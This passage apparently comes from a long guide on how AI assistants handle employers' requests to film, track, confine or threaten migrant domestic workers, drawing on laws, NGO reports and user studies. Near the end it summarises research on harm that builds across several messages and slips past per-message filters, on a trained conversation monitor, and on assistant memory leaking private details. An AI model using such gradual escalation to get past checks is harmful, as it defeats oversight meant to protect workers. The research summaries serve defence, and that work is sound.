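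Singapore has the clearest notice rule. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Privacy of MDWs* (2026), employers must tell a domestic worker about any video recording devices in the home and where they are. She does not have to reveal her location on her rest days. In 2015, the ministry told employers not to put cameras where workers sleep, change or bathe. That year, AWARE's *call to clarify law on filming domestic workers* (2015), which TWC2 also signed, urged the authorities to say publicly that such cameras are illegal. *Maid Cameras*, an article by the Singapore law firm TSMP, notes that filming a worker who changes in her bedroom could amount to outrage of modesty, a criminal offence.

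The table outlines the main rules. They have exceptions, so an assistant should look up the current text before advising on a particular device.

| Place | Telling her about cameras | Recording sound | Bedrooms and bathrooms | Her location and phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Employer must disclose video devices and where they are | No separate rule for homes; secret recording may be harassment | Ministry rules out cameras where she sleeps, changes or bathes; voyeurism is a crime | She need not reveal her rest-day location; unauthorised access to her phone may be a crime |
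| Hong Kong | Privacy regulator tells employers to inform helpers, with narrow exceptions | No separate rule for homes | Regulator advises against cameras in bathrooms and her resting area; voyeurism is a crime | Secret access to her phone may be a crime, depending on the purpose |
| Saudi Arabia | No clear rule for private homes | Cybercrime law covers intercepted communications | Cybercrime law covers invasions of privacy with camera phones and similar devices | Cybercrime law may also cover spying on her phone |
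| United Kingdom | A duty if data-protection law applies | The same duty, and sound is harder to justify | Filming private acts for sexual gratification is a crime; other filming may be harassment | Spying on her or her messages may be stalking; unauthorised access to her phone is a crime |
| United States | Depends on the state; often no duty for silent video in shared rooms | At least one speaker must usually consent; some states require everyone's consent | State laws commonly ban secret filming where people undress | Depends on the state; secret access to her accounts may be a federal crime |

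British stalking law does not require the two people to be "personally connected", so it can apply to an employer not covered by the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour.

American law treats sound more strictly than video, and families can easily get this wrong because many indoor cameras record both. They can avoid the problem by switching off the microphone. Federal law usually requires consent from at least one person in a conversation, so a father at work can't consent to recording the nanny's phone call with her sister. Some American courts let a parent consent on behalf of a small child, which may cover what the nanny says to the baby but not the phone call.

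American domestic workers also have less support if they object. The federal laws that protect union activity and workplace safety don't cover them, according to The FilAm's *Advocating for legal protections for domestic workers (Part 2)*.

### Tracking apps sold for safety

Research on partner abuse has already examined tools that serve both safety and control. In *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Chatterjee and colleagues searched the web and app stores much as an abuser might. They found several hundred apps that someone could use to spy on a partner. Dozens were openly sold as spyware, but most had a legitimate purpose such as finding a lost phone or keeping a child safe. The antivirus and anti-spyware tools they tested failed to flag these dual-use apps as a threat.

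The researchers also found that some developers used advertisements, blogs and customer support to encourage spying on partners. An assistant that explains how to install such an app plays much the same role as customer support. An employer who asks whether the app will notify the nanny may need only an accurate "no" to start monitoring her in secret.

Later work found the same kind of app through searches in languages other than English. Regulators have acted mainly against apps that are openly spyware. SpyFone, for example, secretly collected people's movements and phone activity, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind it from the surveillance business. Such bans don't cover a family-locator app that works as advertised on a child's phone, even if an employer then installs it on a maid's phone.

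An assistant can't judge an app by its name or store description. It needs to consider whose phone the app is on, whether that person knows, and whether she can switch it off without a penalty. A teenager's parents may have good answers to all three questions, but an employer usually has no reason to know where an adult goes on her day off.

### Four requests about monitoring

In the simplest case, parents ask how to set up a nursery camera that their nanny already knows about. They want to see the baby, and a well-placed camera does little to stop the nanny from leaving, so the assistant should help fully. It can suggest placing the camera so that it shows the cot but not the nanny's bed, storing recordings only briefly, and turning off the sound. It can also suggest giving the nanny access to the video. Nannies in the American interviews found this useful during naps, and most parents who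 had not offered it hadn't thought it would help.

If the nanny sleeps in the nursery, the parents can turn the camera off at night, since an adult is already with the baby. One employer in China turned off a bedroom camera whenever the baby was elsewhere. Another told the worker during the job interview where the cameras were, so she had a chance to decline. The assistant could draft a notice like this in the nanny's language: "There is one camera in the nursery, above the cot. It records video but no sound. We can watch it, and so can you. It deletes recordings after three days. There are no cameras in your room or the bathrooms."

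The same parents may later ask an assistant to search the recordings. It can help them check whether the baby finished her bottle, while warning them that the camera may have missed something. It should not list when the nanny went out on Sunday and who visited her. That list has nothing to do with the baby, and it would let the parents see if the nanny was looking for another job.

A request for a hidden camera is harder to judge, because the employer may have a serious reason. Suppose a son writes that his mother has dementia and unexplained bruises, and that he wants to hide a camera in her sitting room to see whether the carer is hitting her. The camera might not make it harder for the carer to leave. The four-question test covers only coercion, so it could allow a camera that breaks privacy law, and the assistant has to check the law separately.

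In Singapore, the assistant should decline to help hide the camera, because the ministry requires employers to disclose such devices. Wherever the son lives, the assistant should first point out that waiting for footage leaves his mother alone with someone he suspects. He can arrange other care today, have a doctor examine the bruises, and contact the police or the local adult-protection service. A visible camera may also deter harm, and one American parent preferred that to finding out about harm afterwards.

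The argument for hiding a camera is that an abuser who knows about it will avoid it, which is a reasonable concern when the only other witness has dementia. If the son lives in an American state that permits hidden video without sound in a shared room, the assistant can explain the legal limits and suggest that he consult the police or a lawyer first. It should never help hide a camera in a bathroom or the carer's bedroom, and a general feeling that she is lazy would not justify hiding one anywhere.

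The third employer asks how to put a tracker on his helper's phone "so we know where she is on Sundays". The tracker would show him if she visited a charity, an embassy or another family, which would make it harder for her to leave. The assistant should decline to recommend an app or explain how to hide one. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibits this help without her consent. Her agreement would not be enough, since she may be afraid to refuse. If she works in Singapore, the assistant can add that she has no duty to say where she goes.

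The assistant can still help the employer with whatever worries him. If he wants to know that his son got home from school, he can put a tracker in the boy's bag and tell the helper about it. If he needs to reach her while she runs errands, he can give her a work phone that she leaves at home on her day off. If he fears an accident, she can choose an emergency contact inside or outside the household.

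The last employer has photographed messages on his maid's phone and wants the assistant to translate them. He writes, "I think she's telling her friends she wants to leave." With a translation, he could learn whether she plans to leave and stop her before she has found somewhere to go. The assistant should decline to translate or summarise the messages, and it should not help him unlock the phone or copy her chats to another device. The photographs may be evidence of a crime, depending on how he got into the phone.

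The employer may be afraid that the worker will leave suddenly and he will have nobody to look after the children. The assistant can help him ask her openly whether she is unhappy, offer better terms and arrange backup childcare. If she has decided to go, it can help him work out her final pay and a fair leaving date.

Some requests to read a worker's messages are harmless. If a carer hands her employer a text from a clinic and asks what it says, the assistant should translate it. An employer who has received threats from a loan shark on his own phone can show the assistant those messages without opening the worker's. If he suspects her of stealing from the family, he should take what he already knows to the police, who can lawfully seek access to her phone.

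## Requests to restrict movement, contact and leaving the job

An employer who learns that his maid wants to leave may ask an AI assistant how to keep her. He can restrict when she goes out or whom she talks to, or penalize her for resigning. Other employers want similar restrictions for ordinary reasons, such as a patient who needs someone nearby at night or recent burglaries on the street.

A curfew on a worker's day off shortens what may be her only chance to visit a charity, an embassy or a family that might hire her. If her employer cancels the day off, she loses that chance. A locked door stops her from going out, and a ban on visitors prevents outsiders from seeing how she lives. Without a phone, she can't call for help or answer a job advertisement.

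A worker who flees without her phone may still struggle to find help. AsiaOne's *'Help me call police'* (2026) describes a video of a distressed helper in Singapore who had reportedly fled her employer's home without her phone. She spoke Punjabi, which the two women she approached couldn't understand, so she asked in writing for the police. The claim that her employer abused her comes from a social media post and is unverified.

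Pressure not to resign can keep a worker in a job even if she isn't locked in. In 2019, HOME and Liberty Shared described a Singapore government system that let former employers leave a reference, usually a complaint, for anyone who later applied to hire the worker. She couldn't find out about the reference until someone applied, and she had no similar way to comment on her employers. A threat to "blacklist" her was therefore easy to believe, even if she had done nothing wrong.

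### The danger of being locked in

Locking a worker in puts her life at risk. If a fire starts while the family is out, she can't get out, and she may try to climb down from a window or balcony. She also can't fetch medicine, buy food or get away from someone who attacks her.

Amnesty International's *Once we step in their homes, we are no longer human* (2026) draws on interviews in Manila with 19 Filipino women who had been domestic workers in Saudi Arabia. One of them, whom the report calls Cleo, arrived there in late 2023. Her employer kept her in the house for months, then locked the fridge to keep food from her and accused her of theft. When Cleo asked to go back to her recruitment agency, the household stripped and searched her before letting her leave. The agency then took her phone, so she hid an old one in her underwear to contact her husband.

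Another woman, Isabel, feared that her employer's husband would rape her. She used to hide from him on the roof, because she could lock the door against him, and she escaped in October 2023 with the help of other Filipinos. The lock protected her because she controlled it. The ILO's *Decent Work for Domestic Workers* (2011), which contains the Domestic Workers Convention and its Recommendation, advises that a live-in worker should have a private room with a lock and hold the key herself.

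### Reasonable limits and confinement

The ILO and IOE handbook gives a more general rule on movement than the ILO's 2012 booklet. A restriction may be acceptable if it addresses a legitimate concern, such as safety or security, and is reasonable and proportionate. For example, locking a worker in the house to protect the family's jewellery would be grossly disproportionate, because the family can lock the jewellery in a safe.

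A nanny on duty can't leave a baby alone in the bath to go for a walk, but an employer who won't let her out after her shift is confining her.

An assistant can tell an employer that locking a worker in is dangerous and a recognised indicator of forced labour without accusing him of the crime, because an indicator is not proof. The handbook also lists withdrawing "privileges", such as the right to leave the workplace, among the threats employers use. An employer who cancels a worker's Sunday off because she burnt the rice is treating her freedom as a reward for good work.

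Article 9 of the Domestic Workers Convention lets live-in workers leave the house during their daily rest, such as a free evening, as well as on their rest days. It also requires states to ensure that workers are free to agree with their employer whether to live in the household.

Article 10 of the ILO's Domestic Workers Convention sets weekly rest at a minimum of 24 consecutive hours. A day off that starts at 9 a.m. and ends with a 7 p.m. curfew gives a worker only ten. The ILO also recommends that a worker who has to work during her weekly rest should get other time off to make up for it, even if her employer pays her extra.

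### Rest days, living in and leaving in the five places

The five places differ widely on whether a worker can live elsewhere or change employers.

| Place | Weekly rest | Living in | Changing employer | If she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | One day; she may agree to be paid instead, except for one day a month | Compulsory | Normally needs her employer's consent | Employer may forfeit a bond of up to S$5,000 if she disappears |
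| Hong Kong | One day in every seven | Compulsory | Normally only after the two-year contract, with exceptions such as abuse | Employer and worker must each notify the immigration authority within seven days |
| Saudi Arabia | One full day | Usual; employer provides housing or an allowance | After one year, or earlier on limited grounds | Employer can report her absent, which may cost her legal status |
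| United Kingdom | 24 hours, or 48 in a fortnight | No general rule | Allowed, but the overseas domestic worker visa normally lasts only six months | Households have no general duty to report it |
| United States | No federal rule; some states require a day | No general rule, but au pairs live with the host family | Depends on her visa | Households have no general duty, but a visa sponsor may have one |

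Singapore lets domestic workers agree to payment for missed rest days, but HOME and Liberty Shared found that employers and agents often decided the number of days off themselves. A worker repaying a recruitment debt may also want the money. An assistant can calculate the payment if she has agreed to it, but it should not help an employer cancel the one rest day a month that she can't exchange for pay.

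The right to change employers is of little use to a worker whose visa is about to expire. In Britain, a worker who leaves an abusive family in the fifth month of a six-month visa can take another job, but few families will hire a nanny for four weeks.

### Research on the live-in rule

Singapore and Hong Kong require migrant domestic workers to live at their employer's address. Tan studied the effects in *When the Home Is Also the Workplace* (2023), interviewing 52 workers and ten employers over four months in 2017 and 2018. She recruited the two groups separately through acquaintances and met them in public places.

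Nine of the workers shared a sleeping space with members of the household, and 21 had rooms that others could enter whenever they liked. Eleven said their employers had limited their food, water or medical care. One worker in Hong Kong, Sally, slept on top of a washing machine and dryer and could not go to bed until the laundry was dry. Five workers lived elsewhere with their employers' agreement, and their employers paid the rent. These workers risked prison or deportation so they could rest after work.

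Tan also reports that most of the Singapore workers said their employers held their phones and passports for "security" and limited when they could go out, and that some employers controlled whom they talked to. One worker, Penny, had no phone, so she gave her letters to her employer to post. She later found many of them in his cupboard. None of the Hong Kong workers or employers reported similar control over phones and contact.

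Both cities have the live-in rule, so it can't explain this difference by itself. Tan points to the bond, which exists in Singapore but not in Hong Kong. This is plausible, because employers in Singapore told her they feared losing money if a worker ran away. But the cities differ in other ways, including their labour laws, and she interviewed only a handful of employers in each. Some Hong Kong employers did set curfews, mainly because they worried that a worker might become pregnant and they would have to keep employing her.

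The interviews can't show how common these practices are. Workers who could meet a researcher in a public place were probably freer than average, so the study may have missed the worst cases. It also included too few workers who lived elsewhere to measure how much difference moving out would make.

Two domestic workers asked the Hong Kong courts to strike down the live-in rule in 2016 and 2017, arguing that it kept them on call day and night. The High Court dismissed both cases, calling the rule an "essential feature" of the scheme for importing workers and noting that many families need care at unusual hours. That need is real, but it doesn't explain why workers must also live with families who need only cooking and cleaning.

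### The state of reform in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia says it has abolished its kafala system. *20-hour days, 2 hours' sleep* (Beltran, 2026) also refers to its abolition in 2025, but reports that advocates still see employers exercising unchecked authority over domestic workers. Amnesty International argues that the system persists because employers keep much of their control over whether migrants can enter, stay in and leave the country.

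Saudi regulations in force since 2024 give domestic workers a weekly day off and limit their working day to ten hours. A worker can change jobs without her employer's permission after a year, or earlier if he has not paid her for three months in a row. But she generally needs his consent to leave the country until she completes her two-year contract.

Amnesty International found that nearly all the women it interviewed had regularly been denied their weekly rest day, and most described long periods when they couldn't leave the house. Many kept their phones but still couldn't always reach their families. One worker, Hana, moved between five related households, one of which had no internet, so she sometimes went three weeks without speaking to her young children.

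Cleo arrived before the 2024 regulations took effect, and Isabel had escaped by then. Cristine arrived in January 2026, so her account is a better guide to current conditions. She said her employer gave her no food for her first three days. When she wanted to go home, the employer's daughter offered her the documents she needed if she agreed not to file charges, and Cristine accepted. The interviews came about through organisations that support returning workers, so they can't show how many households behave this way.

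The government replied that it takes such allegations extremely seriously and pointed to standard contracts, insurance for unpaid wages and ways to change employers if a household breaks the rules, but it gave Amnesty International no data on enforcement. Trade unions had filed a forced-labour complaint against Saudi Arabia with the ILO in June 2025. The government asked the ILO to close the case, and Human Rights Watch (2026) and other groups opposed the request. In March 2026 the ILO's governing body postponed its decision until November.

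An assistant advising a family in Riyadh needs to know how long the worker has been there. It should not say that she can go home whenever she likes, or that she always needs permission to change jobs. If she wants to go home early and her employer is willing, the assistant can explain to him how to consent.

### Restrictions with a good reason

Some patients can't be left alone, so a night carer may have to stay in the house until morning. This is reasonable if she has agreed to it, the family counts the hours and someone relieves her at the end of the shift. The Convention lets national law decide how much standby time counts as work. The ILO recommends limits on standby hours, a rate of pay for them, and extra rest if a call interrupts the carer's normal rest.

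Jenny, one of the workers Tan interviewed, cared for a grandmother with dementia who stayed awake all night. Her employers told her to sleep whenever the grandmother slept, and she got very little sleep for two years. An assistant can help such a family write a rota. Seven ten-hour nights come to 70 hours a week, before any daytime work. A second carer on two of those nights would reduce Jenny's night hours to 50 and give her two nights when she could go out. The family also needs a named person to call if the relief carer doesn't arrive, because few carers would leave a helpless patient alone.

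Families may also have good reasons for rules about guests. Parents can reasonably refuse to let a stranger sleep in a flat with their children, and they might have the same rule for a lodger. A ban on visitors affects the worker less if she can ring anyone she likes and go out every evening to meet friends, but without those freedoms it may leave her with nobody to talk to but the family. An assistant can write a rule such as "Please ask us before inviting someone home" and add that she is free to see friends elsewhere.

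A lock meant to keep one person safe can also trap a live-in worker. Suppose a man with dementia lives with a carer and has twice wandered into traffic, and his daughter asks for a lock he can't open. The assistant can suggest a door alarm first, then a lock that the carer can open at once from the inside, including in a fire or a power cut. It should also suggest asking a doctor or social worker about the father, since the lock restricts his freedom and may need legal authority. If the daughter adds that the carer mustn't have the code, the assistant should not help set up the lock that way, because it would confine the carer as well.

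Singapore's bond is the hardest of these cases because the government puts the employer's money at risk. The S$5,000 bond is more than eight months' pay for a worker earning S$600 a month. HOME and Liberty Shared note that permit conditions also require employers to "control and supervise" the worker, which an anxious family could take as an instruction to keep her indoors.

The financial risk to employers is smaller than the size of the bond suggests. Employers usually provide the bond through an insurer, and many policies offer an option that limits what they would have to repay. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower has said that it keeps only half the bond if the employer made reasonable efforts to find the missing worker and filed a police report. If, hypothetically, one worker in 100 disappeared, the average loss on a S$5,000 bond would be S$50 per worker, or S$25 if the ministry kept half.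 Employers can also avoid liability for some breaches by a worker if they have explained the permit conditions to her and report any violation they learn of.

An assistant should explain these points and offer to translate the permit conditions into the worker's language. It can also suggest that the family tell her she may resign openly and that they will consider a transfer, since a worker who can resign and collect her wages has less reason to leave without notice.

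### Translating a threat to report the worker

Suppose a live-in helper in Hong Kong, who reads little English, tells her employer she is thinking of leaving. He asks an AI assistant to translate this message into Indonesian for her: "If you quit before your contract ends, I will report you to Immigration and they will deport you."

The threat can't frighten her until she can read it. The employer wrote the words, but the assistant would deliver them.

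OpenAI's exception for translating a user's own text doesn't cover such a threat, and the four-question test also counts against translating it. The employer has shown that he wants to stop her from resigning, and the translation would give him a means he lacks and make it harder for her to leave. He could lawfully explain how the contract can end instead.

The message is partly true. The employer does have to notify the immigration authority if the contract ends early, and the worker will probably have to leave Hong Kong within two weeks. But he has this duty whether or not he is angry with her, and he would be reporting the end of a contract, not an offence, so his message turns a routine notice into a punishment. In the United States, the federal forced-labour offence covers people who obtain work through the "threatened abuse of law or legal process", so an employer can commit it by threatening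 to use a genuine legal procedure for the wrong purpose.

If the helper received the same message in English and asked the assistant what it meant, the assistant should translate it in full. She needs to understand the threat to get advice, and she may want to keep it as evidence. The assistant should also tell her that her employer doesn't decide whether she is deported, and suggest contacting the Labour Department, her consulate or a workers' charity. A filter that blocked the message regardless of who sent it would keep her from getting this help.

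The assistant can instead offer to translate a notice like this for the employer: "You may end our contract by giving one month's written notice or paying one month's wages instead. If the contract ends early, you and we must each tell the Immigration Department within seven days. We will pay the wages we owe you and the cost of your journey home. You can ask the Labour Department or your consulate for advice before you decide."

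The notice mentions the same authority as the threat, but it tells the worker that she may leave and how to do it, and it includes nothing the employer could choose to do to punish her. If he asks the assistant to remove the first sentence and the offer of advice, the assistant should keep both, because without them she would see mainly a warning about Immigration. He can add that he hopes she will stay, or offer her a better wage.

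### A curfew, a gate, a phone and a false report

The table applies the test to four more requests, each of which includes a reason.

| Request | Purpose shown | What the answer would add | Effect on leaving | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a 7 p.m. curfew for her Sunday off. She's tired on Mondays." | Rested childcare | A written rule | Less time to seek help or work | A clear starting time on Monday |
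| "How do I lock the gate so she can't get out while we're away?" | Confinement | Instructions for a lock | She can't get out | A gate that keeps strangers out but opens freely from inside |
| "Help me tell her I'm keeping her phone. She uses it while bathing the baby." | The baby's safety | A persuasive message | She can't call for help | A rule against using it during baths |
| "She resigned and moved in with her cousin. Write a report that she ran away." | Punishment or revenge | A false official statement | She may lose her legal status | An accurate notice that the contract has ended |

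The employer who wants a curfew has a reasonable complaint about Mondays, but the worker's sleep on Sunday night is only partly his business. The assistant can write, "Work starts at seven on Monday. Please come in quietly if you are late, and take your key." If she turns up too tired to look after the baby safely, he can raise it with her as he would with any employee. A weeknight curfew needs the same care, because her evening is her own once she has finished work. A worker who is 16 or 17 may need a responsible adult to know where she is, but that adult should also help her stay in touch with her family.

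If a family asks how to lock a gate so that a live-in worker can't get out, the assistant should decline to give instructions and say that she could die in a fire. The family may have been thinking about burglars and worded the request badly. A gate that needs a key from the street but opens with a handle from the garden protects both the house and the worker. If the family is going away for a week, the assistant should also ask whether she has food, money and a number to call. Smart locks that an assistant can operate itself raise further problems, but the worker still needs to be able to get out freely.

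The phone request involves a real danger, since a baby can drown in a few minutes while an adult looks at a screen. The assistant should help the parent write a firm rule that the nanny must not use her phone while bathing the baby, but should keep it on silent and within reach so she can call an ambulance if the baby stops breathing. The assistant should not write a message that justifies taking the phone away, even for the working day. Switching off the internet at night could also isolate her, especially if she calls home after work. Tan describes a worker, Jill, who had to stop calling her family because the grandmother in the next room complained about the noise. Headphones or a call from another room might have solved this.

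The assistant should refuse to write the false report. The employer knows that the worker resigned and where she is, so he has no innocent reason to say she ran away. In Saudi Arabia, such a report could leave her without legal status, and an accusation of theft could lead to her arrest anywhere. Workers know this, and when Isabel escaped, she left all her belongings behind so that nobody could accuse her of stealing. The assistant can instead help the employer state the date the contract ended, that she resigned, and what he still owes her.

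If a worker really has gone missing, the employer should report it promptly, because she may be hurt. The assistant can suggest ringing her, her emergency contact, nearby hospitals and the police, and help him write a report of when he last saw her and what she was wearing. The report should leave out guesses about a boyfriend or missing jewellery. If he mentions that they argued and he hit her the night before, the report should include that, because the police need to know that she may have fled and may be afraid to go back.

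## Replying across a conversation and acting through devices

Suppose a mother in Hong Kong asks an assistant to tell her new helper that the family will keep the first month's wages as a deposit. She has just paid an agency and is afraid of losing the money. A good reply could be, "I can help you protect the agency fee. Hong Kong law doesn't allow a deposit taken from wages, so I've left it out. A deposit would also make it hard for her to leave if the job went badly. Here is a note that promises her full pay each month and a bonus after a year. You could also ask whether the agency would replace her free of charge."

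The assistant deals with the fee first because the mother is worried about it. It tells her that the note doesn't cover the deposit, so she doesn't send it thinking that it does. As its reason, it gives the deposit's effect on the helper, which would be the same whatever the mother intended. It doesn't accuse her of trying to trap anyone, since her message shows only that she is worried about money.

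### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate 3,840 chatbot replies. The questions were neutral, such as a request for classic jokes, and each came with a good or bad reason for asking. The reply answered in full, refused flatly, refused with an explanation, pointed to related information, or gave a vague partial answer without indicating that anything was missing.

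People liked full answers best. Among the other replies, vague partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness the least, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explained refusals came in between. Whether participants had a good or bad reason for asking made almost no difference.

A vague answer would serve the mother badly, however. If she got a note about pay that didn't mention the deposit, she might add it herself and never learn that it is unlawful. An assistant can help her as much as possible and still say what it left out. Zheng and colleagues didn't test quite that combination, since their closest reply offered related information instead of a finished alternative. Their participants were also role-playing, and people may react differently when an assistant questions something they actually want to do.

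*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, an August 2026 taxonomy of refusals by Li, Wang and colleagues, covers 3,200 replies that 16 models gave to 200 harmful prompts. An AI judge sorted the replies, and the researchers checked its sorting against their own labels for 100 of them. The models declined 77 per cent of the time.

| What the refusals contained | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| A reason based on ethics, law or harm | 70% |
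| No reason | 23% |
| A reason based on the model's own rules | 6% |
| A claim that the model was unable to help | 1% |
| An offer of other help | 55% |
| Alternative help in the same reply | 39% |

The 70 per cent figure includes replies that simply point out that something is illegal or would hurt someone, such as the reply to the mother, so it doesn't mean that models moralised that often. But Li and colleagues found that refusals often condemned the request and did little to soften the message. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4 per cent or less.

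An assistant can also insult users by expressing concern. Some models answered violent requests by suggesting mental-health support, which implies that the user is ill. An assistant would make a similar mistake if it told the mother to get help for her anxiety when she had asked about money. Li and colleagues studied only what the models wrote, so their results don't show which wording makes users ashamed, angry or more careful.

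Explanations may also become less effective when repeated. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave 599 people 18 exchanges each with an AI system that never, occasionally or often refused. Giving a reason made occasional refusals more satisfying but did not help with frequent ones. The system refused because it lacked reliable information, so the finding may not apply to refusals to help withhold wages. It is still a reason not to add a warning to every reply to an employer.

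Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. Developers therefore shouldn't judge replies to employers by satisfaction alone, because an employer may be pleased with a reply that wrongly says he can keep a worker's passport.

### What changes employers' conduct

None of these studies followed what people did after a refusal. Several trials have tested other ways of influencing people who employ domestic workers, though most measured knowledge or intentions.

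*Experimental Interventions Using Mass Media to Change Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices*, by Boittin, Herman and colleagues, describes a trial in Hong Kong that showed members of the public, including employers, a video or a poster about domestic workers' rights. The video improved knowledge of five subjects, including rest hours, agency fees and the rule on holding passports. Attitudes and willingness to act against abuse changed much less. A later article on the trial, *Growing Awareness to Reduce Labor Abuse* (Boittin, Mo and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on a fall in public acceptance of mistreatment. Both rely on survey answers, so they don't show whether any employer returned a passport.

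Employers in the Hong Kong survey found it more acceptable than other people did to monitor a worker's phone and to wake her at night to look after children. So an assistant will often hear about these practices from people who see little wrong with them.

The UN migration agency's campaign IOM X (2017) also had trouble changing attitudes. It surveyed people in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand before and after the release of *Open Doors*, a 22-minute drama about three families and their domestic workers. Knowledge rose by an average of 27 per cent, and 76 per cent of viewers said they strongly intended to adopt better practices. Yet about 60 per cent still agreed that live-in workers should be available at any time. The surveys had no comparison group and recorded only what people said they would do.

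The ILO tried to reach employers earlier, when they were choosing an agency. The UN Innovation Network's *Behavioural Insights & Immersive Experiences to Promote Fair Recruitment* describes an online trial in Hong Kong that compared ways of framing a message to employers about this choice. The trial did not address how employers treat workers. The ILO used the findings in campaign videos for an online game in which the player hires a domestic worker.

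Better evidence on how employers treat domestic workers comes from *Picture This* (Barsbai, Bartoš and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 1,987 Filipino women leaving for their first domestic jobs in Saudi Arabia or Hong Kong. The researchers encouraged about half of them to show a family photograph and give a packet of dried mangoes to their new employer. Two years later, this group scored 0.035 standard deviations better on an index of eleven kinds of treatment, such as violence, food and late pay. That difference is tiny and could be due to chance (p = 0.108). The gain was 0.066 standard deviations in Hong Kong, which was statistically significant, and close to zero in Saudi Arabia.

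Barsbai's policy brief *Reducing the mistreatment of migrant workers* (2026) presents the results more strongly. It highlights that 4 per cent of the encouraged workers in Saudi Arabia reported sexual harassment, compared with 7 per cent of the others. This difference would matter a great deal if the photograph caused it, but with eleven measures in two places, a few results are likely to look good by chance. A commentary in Rappler adds that employers have usually seen a worker's details before they hire her, and that agencies prefer women with dependants because these women complain less. A photograph of a worker's children may therefore remind some employers how badly she needs the job.

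Barsbai notes that nobody has yet tested whether telling employers directly about migrant workers' rights would improve treatment. An assistant might do better than a poster because it answers while the employer is deciding what to do. But it might not, since most of the Lebanese employers who knew the rule on passports ignored it. Developers could find out by following volunteer households for several months and asking the workers privately what had changed.

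### Five ordinary requests

A father in Singapore sends an assistant five messages in the same chat over about three months. He has a two-year-old and a new live-in helper.

| Request | Likely reason | What it could add to the others | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which camera should we get for the living room?" | Watching the toddler | A record of when she goes out | A camera that faces the play area and that the helper knows about |
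| "Write a rule that our helper is home by 8 p.m. on Sundays." | An early start on Monday | Less time to find help or another job | A starting time for Monday |
| "We lent her S$1,800. Make a schedule to deduct S$300 a month." | She needed money at home | A debt to the people she lives with | Six instalments, no added charges, and a line saying she may leave before repaying |
| "Where should we keep her passport so it doesn't get lost?" | Fear of losing it | She can't travel without asking | A drawer in her room that only she can open |
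| "Write her a letter about what happens if she leaves before her contract ends." | Planning childcare | A reason to think she can't go | A letter that begins with her freedom to leave |

None of these requests would justify suspicion on its own. Together they touch on restriction of movement, debt bondage and retention of identity documents, and a badly worded letter could add a threat. By the fourth message, the helper owes the family money and may not have her passport. Either could stop her from leaving, and this shared effect matters more than the number of indicators.

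The answer should start to change at that point. If the passport question came alone, the assistant would only need to suggest the drawer and briefly say why she should hold the key. When it follows the loan question, the assistant should add that she must be able to take her passport and leave even while she owes money. Otherwise the family could come to treat the passport as security for the debt.

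The fifth answer should change more. Someone who asked only for the letter could get a standard summary of notice, final pay and travel. In this conversation, a standard letter might also mention the unpaid loan, which the helper could read as a reason she has to stay. The assistant could instead write: "You may leave this job before your contract ends. Please give us the notice in the contract. We will pay your wages up to your last day and buy your ticket home. You still owe us S$1,200, but you do not have to stay until you have repaid it. Your passport stays with you. If you would rather work for another family in Singapore, we will talk to you about a transfer."

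The assistant should tell the father that it included the loan and the passport because together they could make the helper feel unable to leave. If the family has her passport, he should return it that day, since keeping it is an offence in Singapore. The assistant has no grounds to accuse him, since the helper may have asked for the loan, and he may want the letter because she is thinking of going home to get married. But if he replies that he wants the letter to make her stay until she has repaid everything, the assistant should decline to write it.

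How suspicious the pattern is depends on how common it is among employers who are not coercive. Suppose 7 per cent of employers are coercive, using the forced-labour rate from the ILO's Singapore survey as a rough stand-in, and that they are twice as likely as others to make each request. If the requests were independent, five of them would multiply the odds of coercion by 2⁵, or 32, and raise its probability from 7 to 71 per cent.

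The five requests aren't independent, because one nervous new employer could easily make all of them. If each request multiplied the odds by only 1.2, the probability would be 16 per cent. Both multipliers are invented, and the gap between the results shows that an assistant can learn little from counting signs. The letter above is suitable in either case.

### Harm spread over several messages

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the term "intent drift" for a gradual change in a conversation's purpose. A filter that checks each message separately can miss this change because each message looks reasonable after the one before.

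In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested how models respond to malicious goals from twelve risk categories. They put each goal to a model in one message, then had another AI play a user who pursued it over several steps.

| Model | Harm score, one message | Harm score, several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% |
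| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 14.4% |

These models are small, and the best current ones may do better. The simulated users also knew from the start what they wanted. An employer may instead tighten one rule after another without a plan, which gives an assistant less to detect.

Guo and colleagues then trained a separate model to monitor the conversation. It could let a message pass or advise the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, reshape the answer, suggest another goal or refuse. Training rewarded it for staying silent in harmless conversations and for stepping in only once or twice in harmful ones. The model made conversations significantly less harmful and seldom blocked legitimate requests.

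The assistant would do well to show the same restraint with the father, since one clear explanation is better than five warnings. Asking about his purpose fits less well with OpenAI's rule that an assistant shouldn't question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. The assistant could instead ask who holds the key to the drawer, because the answer affects its advice.

The assistant should also become more helpful again if the employer clears up a misunderstanding. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) describes a test of this on 14 models. The test compares conversations where the user explains a harmless purpose with ones where the user only objects or says nothing informative.

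If the father opened a new chat each time, an assistant without memory would see five unrelated requests. Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, which could let them connect the loan with the passport. But *PersistBench* (2026) warns that irrelevant memories may leak into new tasks or make an assistant agree more with a user's biases. For example, a complaint in March that the helper is lazy could affect an answer about her wages in June. An assistant has good reason to remember the loan, but it doesn't need to store the father's opinion of her character.

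Stored facts can also reach other people. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini would put remembered private details into emails when the user had not mentioned them in that conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9 per cent, and the details included immigration status and treatment after a miscarriage. If a family had told its assistant that the helper was pregnant, the same kind of error could reveal her pregnancy in an email to her agency.

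### When the assistant can act

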